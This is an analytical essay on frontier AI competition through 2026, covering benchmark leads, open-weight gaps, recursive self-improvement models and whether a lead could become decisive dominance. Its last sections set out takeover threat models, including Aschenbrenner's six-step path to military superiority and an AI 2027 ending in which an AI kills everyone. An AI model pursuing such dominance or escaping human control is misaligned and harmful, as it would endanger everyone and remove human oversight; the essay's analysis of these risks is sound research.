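In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has since risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.17 points a month. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 166. At 1.17 points a month, that three-point gap put Google about two and a half months behind.

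Another method is to look up when the leaders passed the follower's score. Astra did so on its release in early September, about six weeks before Google released Argon to the public on October 13. Google had already given Argon to some partners on September 30, and the gap to that date is under four weeks.

The methods disagree because the top score rises in jumps. When a company releases a much better model, every rival immediately falls several points behind, although the releases may be only weeks apart. Converting points into months spreads this progress evenly over the year. The length of a lead in months also depends on how fast the top score is rising. Before reasoning models, it rose by only 6 points a year, so a three-point gap would have equaled a six-month lead.

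### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the best model in the world for 352 days, from March 14, 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 new leaders between then and June 2026, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed the longest of these, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two explanations for this. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, or competition may have become much fiercer. A third possibility is that companies release models more often. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025. In the two periods before that, the averages were 120 and 213 days. If a company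 replaces its own best model every seven weeks, each model will lead for only seven weeks, even if no rival catches up.

This has happened a good deal. In 8 of the 17 changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. The picture looks different if one follows companies instead of models, using the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026:

| Company in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 352 |
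| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | At least 84 |

OpenAI led for 86% of the time between GPT-4's release and June 2026. Rivals overtook it four times before that June, and each time it regained the lead within three months. Its lead was much steadier than "seven weeks" suggests, though never large. The index may also slightly overrate OpenAI, because Claude models have tended to be better at long practical computer tasks than their overall scores suggest.

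Many of the changes of leader were by tiny margins. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had led for a year, by 0.3 points, when the margin of error on GPT-4's score was several points either way. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also re-estimates old scores whenever it adds tests or models, which can change who led in the past. In its earlier figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, by 161.3 to 161.0, but in the September figures Fable 5 is ahead by 162.5 to 161.7.

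### The order in late 2026

OpenAI took first place on Epoch AI's index in September with Astra, which first scored 166 points, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had caught up. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index after another round of releases in November. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level at the end of the year, with Google close behind. On November 26, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) called the newer Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement for Google, though still overrated.

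Other testers don't always agree with Epoch AI about the order. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on September 3, put Astra five points below Fable 5.1 on its own index. Later that month Artificial Analysis changed some of the index's tests. One of the additions was a version of AutomationBench, on which Astra had improved sharply. The two models then tied at 53. The lead disappeared although neither model had changed, so a lead of a few points on any one index is weak evidence that a company is ahead.

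### The gap to models anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Most of the leading developers that do this are Chinese. Anyone with enough computing power can run or modify these open-weight models. People can use closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT only through services that their developers control. The time lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one is a useful measure of how long only a few companies control an ability.

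Epoch AI measured this gap for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which that model would have been roughly level with the best model in the world. "Roughly level" is a generous standard. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average gap in points was 8, which gives a third estimate:

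| How one measures it | Gap |
|---|---|
| Date match, counting a statistical near-tie as catching up | 4 months |
| Date match, requiring a higher score | 6 months |
| 8 points, at 14 points a year | 7 months |

People usually quote the four-month figure, which is the lowest of the three. Even that figure had grown slightly, from an average of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

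Cloutier and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early chatbots, reasoning models and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. The time roughly halved with each era. Open models took eight and a half months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but under five months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of agents.

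Both findings can be right, because closed models keep improving while open ones catch up. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, it scored one point above the five-month-old Opus 4.5 on Epoch AI's index, but seven and a half points below GPT-5.4 Pro, then the leader. Open models were matching older closed models sooner without narrowing the gap to the best current one.

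The gap may be wider in practice than on the index. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. They also describe an experiment in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work. Fable 5.1 and Astra were about equally good, while the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks SemiAnalysis chose, but the firm's staff preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

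### How followers catch up

Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle. A frontier developer finds a promising new method, trains a model with it and jumps ahead. Its rivals then work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap.

Competitors can often start work on matching a model before it comes out. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for programs that beat professional poker players. To people in the field, both suggested that OpenAI was working on reasoning models. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models think for longer. OpenAI released o1-preview that September. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored about four points higher than o1-preview on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek also published a description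 of how it had trained R1, so developers who had missed the earlier clues could learn the method from that.

Knowing that a method works helps a follower even without the details. The leader has to try many ideas that fail, while a follower can put its whole budget behind the one that succeeded.

People carry knowledge between companies too. California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic will remember which experiments were a waste of time, even without taking any documents. In the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed, Meta set up a new laboratory and hired many researchers from its rivals. When Llama 4 Maverick came out in April 2025, it was more than 11 points behind the best model. A year later, the new laboratory's first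 model, Muse Spark, was 6 points behind. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so the new staff can't be given credit for the whole improvement.

A follower can also train its model on a rival's outputs, which researchers call distillation. It sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. But the copy learns only what the questions covered, and imitation alone will not take it past the original. Companies try to make copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning from users.

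Finally, rivals use similar chips. Nvidia sells to nearly every frontier developer, and Google, which designs its own chips, rents them to Anthropic. So a training method that works for one company will usually run on another's machines. Chinese developers have less access to the best chips because of American export controls, which may partly explain why they have stayed behind. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

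Rivals can't distill the leader's model until the leader releases it or somebody steals it. A company could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, though it could still lose staff to rivals.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

All these measurements compare released models, and companies finish models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before its release. They suppose that Anthropic finished training the model behind Claude Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, in which case it would have had the model for 114 days before releasing it. At 14 points a year, scores rise more than 4 points in 114 days, which is more than the gap between Google and the leaders in October.

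Delays between finishing a model and releasing it can hide a lead or create a false one. Suppose two companies release equally good models on the same day, one after four months of testing and the other after two weeks. The companies look level, but the first finished its model three and a half months earlier and may have a better one in training. If both companies wait equally long, the gap between their release dates roughly matches the real lead.

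Tests that have become too easy also make leads look shorter. Besides its near-perfect results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI. A rival could match all three results a month later and still be much worse at harder tasks. Testers respond by replacing their tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the best models had all but mastered it, and added long office projects with thousands of source files. An index that combines many tests is less affected, as long as some of them are still hard for the best models.

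### Sacks's "Goldilocks" argument

In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks argued that the short leads had disproved a popular fear about AI. Sacks is a technology investor who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reports that he posted the argument on X on a Saturday. "Doomer narratives", he wrote, had predicted a rapid take-off in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. He saw the opposite happening in three ways:

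- The leading models were clustering around similar scores.
- Companies kept leapfrogging one another, which should be impossible once one of them has achieved a rapid take-off.
- Models were specialising, for example in coding or mathematics, instead of one model becoming best at everything.

Sacks described a "Goldilocks" situation in which five major American companies were competing hard, progress was quick, and nobody had a monopoly on a powerful technology. He acknowledged that this could change, and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

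The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted Sacks's post in full on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme predictions about AI, both utopian and destructive. He found the replies to the post "rather unconvincing".

A better reply came a month later from the blogger Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. He compared such arguments to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a great war had been a fever dream because no war had come. He criticised Sacks, but mainly Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, who had called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Zvi also thought people were underrating GPT-5. He argued that it was about as big an advance on GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, but seemed small because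 OpenAI and its rivals had released so many models in between.

Zvi's point applies especially to a take-off. The feared feedback begins when AI can do most of the work of AI research, and no company had such a model in August 2025. Until one does, people who expect a take-off and people who don't should both expect companies to copy and overtake one another, so seeing this happen is little evidence about whether a take-off will come.

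Sacks's evidence counts against one version of take-off, in which a single laboratory has a secret insight and is years ahead of everyone before its AI starts to improve itself. If a take-off does come, several companies will probably be close together when it begins. That is a reason for concern, because developers in the model by Armstrong and colleagues take the fewest precautions when the contest is close. People who still expect a take-off should say what they would see beforehand. One plausible sign is that the leaders would pull further ahead as their own AI did more of their research.

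By late 2026, after more than a year of further testing, Sacks's observation about specialisation had held up the least well of those he made. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kan and colleagues likewise ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their test of 11 valuable fields but found it poor at software engineering. These differences are real, but three points is less than three months of progress. OpenAI was competing with Anthropic in programming and was only a little behind, so a customer could have used either company's model for that work.

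Leapfrogging continued, with first place on the index passing from OpenAI to Google in November 2025, back to OpenAI in December, to Anthropic in June 2026 and to OpenAI again in September. Sacks was right that leapfrogging couldn't happen after one company had taken off, so these changes are good evidence that none had done so by September, at least with a model it was willing to release. But xAI and Meta, the other two of his five companies, haven't led the index at all since GPT-4's release.

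Clustering is the observation that bears most directly on whether anyone is escaping. These are the best scores of each company when Sacks wrote and about a year later, all from the same edition of Epoch AI's index:

| | August 9, 2025 | September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 144.4 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 150.0 | 161.7 |
| Google | 145.8 | 157.1 |
| xAI | 146.9 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 155.2 |
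| Best Chinese model | 144.8 | 157.3 |

The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring American companies fell from 17 points to about 7, mostly because Meta recovered. The best Chinese model was about 5 points behind the leader on both dates. So Sacks's description of the field was, if anything, more accurate in 2026 than when he wrote it.

However, the field had also split. In 2025 OpenAI led alone, and the next three companies were within three points of one another. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together led everyone else by more than four points, or about four months at the current pace. Such a gap would be expected if the two leaders were beginning to benefit from their own AI, but also if they had spent more or released their models at a good moment. Six weeks later Gemini 4 Argon reduced Google's gap to three points.

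## Whether automated AI research could bring a sudden jump

At the current pace, a company two or three months behind has only slightly worse AI. If progress became several times faster, the same delay would mean a larger gap in capability. The main reason to expect such a speed-up is that AI has begun to do AI research. Researchers call the feedback that would drive it, in which AI helps build better AI, recursive self-improvement (RSI).

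### From Good to Christiano

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the argument in 1965. In a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind.

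The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the first redesign made a machine 10% better, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the machine would never be more than about 21% better than the original.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, debated the idea with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project might get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. He argued that people had improved their tools for centuries, but always with much the same brains. An AI could work on the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms", as he put it in a post quoted in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), and each solution would make it better at finding the next.

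Hanson replied that most useful innovations are small and that teams copy and trade them, so no single team was likely to get ahead of all the others combined. But he thought machine intelligence might make the economy double every few weeks, since farming and then industry had each made it grow many times faster. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would capture the growth or many would share it.

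Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2018 that take-off would be continuous. He expected developers to start automating AI research as soon as that helped a little, so somebody would build an AI that was decent at research before anyone built a superb one. By the time the superb one arrived, progress would already be fast, and competitors would have decent ones of their own. He called a take-off "slow" if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output now takes more than 20 years to double, so even a slow take-off would involve growth of about 19% a year over those four years.

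Continuous progress passes through every intermediate level, but it may do so very quickly. Going from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take a working year requires task length to double about eight times. That takes two years and eight months if it doubles every four months, and 16 weeks if it doubles every two weeks. With enough data points, a chart would show a smooth curve in both cases, but a government that needed six months to write a rule would finish before AI reached year-long tasks only in the slower case.

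Smooth changes can also push a process over a threshold. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite a layer at a time. As long as each neutron led on average to slightly less than one new neutron, the reaction died away. Eventually another layer raised the average to slightly more than one, and the reaction grew by itself.

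### When the loop speeds up

The corresponding number for AI research, usually written r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling also takes more research because ideas get harder to find.

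If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.4 times as much research as the one before. The company has twice as many AI researchers after each doubling, so the next one takes less time. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for each of four doublings, if the first takes 12 |
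|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

So progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. If r stayed at 2, there would be infinitely many doublings in about three and a half years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model must break down at some point.

Even with a low r, automating research could sharply speed up progress before the pace began to fade. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation of the loop, puts this initial speed-up at between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It uses values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which allow for both a fade and an explosion.

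The range is wide because r is hard to measure. Few fields have frequent records of how much effort went into research and how much the software improved. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* surveys the methods for estimating r and applies them to several kinds of software, including chess programs. The estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, fall on both sides of 1, with very large uncertainty. The essay's main criticism is that both effort and results are poorly measured. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some usual statistical assumptions can change an estimate of software progress by close to a factor of ten. The answer depends on whether r is above or below 1, and these data are too rough to settle that.

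In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Wu and eight co-authors break the loop into links. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. As an invented example, suppose 10% better AI provides 8% more research labour, 10% more labour provides 5% more useful research, and 10% more research makes AI 12% better. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.5 by 1.2 gives 0.48, so each trip round the loop returns less than half of the improvement that started it. The product has to reach 1 for the loop to sustain itself. Using the data available in September 2026, Wu and colleagues found that the real loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, but seemed to be getting stronger.

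The futurist Ramez Naam was more doubtful the same month. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

### Whether scarce chips would stop it

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models, and that takes chips. A company whose AI suddenly did the work of a million researchers would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. AI might design better chips too, but factories take years to build, so new ones would do little to speed up a take-off that lasted months.

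How much this limits the loop depends on whether extra thought can make up for missing experiments. A good researcher might learn from a small test what a worse one would need a large test to discover. This table shows how much total research effort rises if the number of chips stays the same, under two common assumptions:

| Research labour multiplied by | Effort if labour can partly replace chips | Effort if it mostly cannot |
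|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 times | 2 times |

The middle column takes the square root of labour times chips, and the last takes their harmonic mean, which can never more than double here. If the last column is right, progress eventually slows down whatever the value of r. If the middle column is right, doubling the number of AI researchers adds only 41% to research effort, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 2. (The simulation described above already holds chips constant when it defines r, so its threshold stays at 1.)

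Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, a company without enough chips to enlarge its training runs would find fewer such gains, even with excellent AI researchers. Epoch AI also suspects that better training data accounts for most software progress.

### The state of the loop in late 2026

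METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated in November that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. By then, the best public models could complete tasks that take people up to 27 hours about half the time, compared with about an hour in March 2025. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

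These are tests, mostly of software work, but OpenAI has also published figures on its own research. In September it announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. But people still chose the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

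OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents working without help succeeded on 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March, and on 46% in October. That is a fast improvement, but agents still failed or needed help on more than half of these tasks.

Noam Brown, a researcher OpenAI hired before its first reasoning models, reportedly said that automating AI research was the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, meanwhile called for the industry to slow down.

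Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for the loop, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met if the overall abilities of Anthropic's models are improving, or are about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

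METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

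The public can't check the best evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. If that was the real reason, Anthropic thinks it knows something about automating research that would help its rivals, as one would expect if developers were racing to automate it.

Outsiders who saw only the public models would also have missed much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they could see one large step and otherwise no change of pace. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models helped raise the estimate on the company's own index to about 1.9 times.

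Even with a numerical threshold, there were arguments about when Anthropic crossed it. In August the company wrote in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The term RSI is even vaguer. In a note published by METR (2026), two of Wu's co-authors complain that people define it in very different ways.

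### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output. If half of ordinary progress comes from more chips and half from better software, and chips keep contributing the same amount, software has to contribute three times as much to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three. If research depends equally on labour and on chips for experiments, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she guesses that labour would currently have to rise about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimated 12.

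The people most alarmed by METR's assessment were at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used for his baseline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding Anthropic up by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, they now expect that in 2027 some company will have AI researchers so good that it would rather use them alone than the best human researchers without AI.

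Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. One is that full automation of AI research will come sooner than people thought, and Davidson considers the evidence for this strong. The other is that progress will keep accelerating after that. For this, he goes round the loop link by link:

- Better AI seems to provide much more research labour than he had expected.
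- That labour is somewhat more useful than he had thought. Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in its training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. The evidence doesn't test the milder view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
- Research effort may also be improving AI a bit more than he had thought, since some of the acceleration in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI.

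Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is "far from inevitable", which seems fair. A company can double its pace once, as Anthropic appears to have done, whether r is above or below 1. Several further doublings without a matching increase in chips would be much stronger evidence that r is above 1.

### How a lead could become a finish

Since GPT-4 lost first place, the top model has typically stayed there for about seven weeks. The value of a lead of that length depends on how quickly AI is improving. If two companies are on the same path and one is seven weeks ahead, the ratio of their time horizons is

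2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

A seven-week lead is about 1.6 months, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months the ratio is 2^0.45, or about 1.4. If the doubling time were two weeks, the same lead would cover three and a half doublings, and the ratio would be about 11.

| Time horizons double every | Value of a seven-week lead | Leader's horizon when the rival's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.2 times | 32 hours |
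| 3.6 months | 1.4 times | 37 hours |
| 1 month | 3 times | 82 hours |
| 2 weeks | 11 times | 305 hours |

At today's pace, the leader's AI can finish in one attempt a task that its rival's might manage if the task were split in two. With a two-week doubling time, the leader's AI could take on projects of nearly eight working weeks, while its rival's could manage less than one week. The ratio between these task lengths depends only on the length of the lead and the doubling time, so it is more reliable than the figures in hours.

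The two-week doubling time is an illustration, and would be 15 times as fast as the pace of 2019–2025. If time horizons sped up as much as software does in the simulation, the median speed-up of 8 times would give a doubling time of just under four weeks, and the highest, 32 times, would give about one week. The doubling time could also fall to two weeks gradually. If it started at 3.6 months and each doubling took 71% as long as the one before, as happens when r is 2, it would get there after six doublings, or about eleven months.

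The competition between AI companies could therefore become a race in the strict sense, with a finish line, even if nobody ever saw AI make a sudden jump. While the doubling time is constant, a seven-week lead gives a company the same advantage next year as this year, and companies can keep overtaking each other. Once the doubling time starts shrinking, the advantage from that lead grows each month. The finish line would be the point at which one company's AI could keep accelerating its own progress, because a rival that got there later would face a widening gap.

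For automated research to give one company a large lead, the acceleration would have to continue through many doublings on the chips the company already had. If it soon faded, the leader would have only a modest advantage. The leader would also have to keep its gains to itself. Rivals now copy released models, hire one another's staff and guess methods from published papers. Faster progress would make each of these less useful, since a method that took three months to copy would be six or seven doublings old. But stealing the model itself could still close the gap in a day. The lead would also last only if no rival made up for its late start with more chips.

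Even then, the follower would reach every level seven weeks after the leader. The leader would have to use those weeks to gain an advantage that the follower could not undo by reaching the same level later. Christiano's argument suggests that this would be difficult, because the follower would have AI nearly as good as the leader's and would probably have seen the acceleration coming. Yudkowsky's reactor analogy suggests the opposite, because a small difference at the threshold can determine whether a reaction dies out or grows.

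### Research is jagged too

Many sceptics accept that AI speeds up AI research but doubt that this will cause runaway progress. In March 2026, for example, Lambert expected at least a year of rapid progress. He thought self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast take-off.

The sceptics' best argument is that a research project is a series of different tasks, and AI is much better at some than at others. Suppose AI does half of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The project takes half as long, and no improvement in the automated half can make it any faster. If AI does 90% of the work, the project can go at most ten times as fast as before. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

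Some of those tasks call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction, like management, is hard to train for, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics.

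AI's time horizons, the lengths of task it can complete at a given success rate, are longer on tests than in real work. Public models succeed half the time on METR's tasks of up to 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on its own researchers' tasks of two to four hours. The difference is roughly ninefold, though the models and methods differed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used a stricter threshold, an 80% success rate. His horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

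These figures cast doubt on Cotra's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive. A researcher can work ten times as fast only if at most a tenth of the old work still takes as long as before. That is hard to believe of researchers whose agents fail most half-day tasks. But Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than OpenAI's were, and researchers may have reorganised their work around what agents do well. If neither is true, Anthropic's pace has probably risen by less than METR thinks, or for other reasons.

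Slow tasks hold research back only as long as they stay slow, however, and automating the last of them can bring the largest speedup. Automating 50% of the work can make research at most 2 times as fast, automating 90% at most 10 times, and automating 99% at most 100 times. Jaggedness may therefore delay a jump and make it sharper. If judgment is the last part of research to be automated, progress might seem disappointing for years and then speed up abruptly when AI learns to do that too, unless a shortage of chips holds it back.

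The jump might also be confined to AI research. Wu distinguishes narrow abilities from broad ones because AI could keep getting better at raising its scores on AI research benchmarks without improving at most other valuable work. A company with such an AI would have won the race to automate research but would still be competing with everyone else to sell software that can do a bookkeeper's job.

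## Whether the first to arrive keeps an advantage

A company that automates AI research seven weeks before its rival gains little if nothing else has changed by the time the rival catches up. People who think arriving first is decisive therefore have to explain what the leader would do in those seven weeks. The most detailed explanations are about military power, because the people who wrote them were thinking about the United States and China. A company could also gain customers and money without dominating anyone, but that kind of advantage works differently.

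### From a lead to lasting dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest case in June 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, he argued that countries with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would completely dominate countries without it. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a similar story month by month, with an invented American company called OpenBrain in the lead. The reasoning has six steps:

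1. A developer automates AI research, and a lead of some months becomes a large gap in ability.
2. Rivals fail to copy or steal its AI while the gap opens.
3. The AI does the work of a vast number of scientists and engineers, and gets through decades of technological progress in a few years.
4. Robots and automated factories produce the new weapons in quantities that nobody else can match.
5. The resulting forces can defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.
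6. The winner uses its superiority to stop everyone else from catching up.

Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as historical evidence. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq.

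At that rate, however, a seven-week lead would equal only about 16 months of ordinary progress, and armies rarely lose wars because their tanks are 16 months older. A short lead is decisive only if progress is much faster. Aschenbrenner thinks progress could be that fast, with perhaps a few months between roughly human-level AI and AI that could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking alone. In the summary of *AI 2027*, AI research eventually runs at 2,000 times its normal pace, so seven weeks would contain about 270 years of ordinary research. But that figure covers AI software, not tanks or missiles, and Kokotajlo and colleagues note that research at such speeds would soon bring diminishing returns.

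No company wins outright in either story. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain races on and its AI kills everyone. In the other, the American government merges the country's leading AI projects, and a committee of officials and OpenBrain executives takes control. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over the leading laboratories. A company has no army, so to complete the last two steps it would need a government's help or have to overcome a government's resistance. These steps therefore depend on political decisions, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

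### Where the critics stop

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether reaching AGI first would be enough to dominate rivals. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. Progress may be continuous enough that no single level gives its owner dominance over everyone one level below, though people who urge their country to race seem to assume that one does. An AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A decisive strategic advantage would then require a large gap, which the leader would have to open while rivals were copying its work.

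The American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson (2026) also doubt, in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, that a leader could pull away. They expect self-improvement to meet diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Unless the returns were exponential, they argue, rivals would soon catch up once their own AI began improving itself. Their argument holds if the leader's progress is slowing by then, but not if it is still accelerating.

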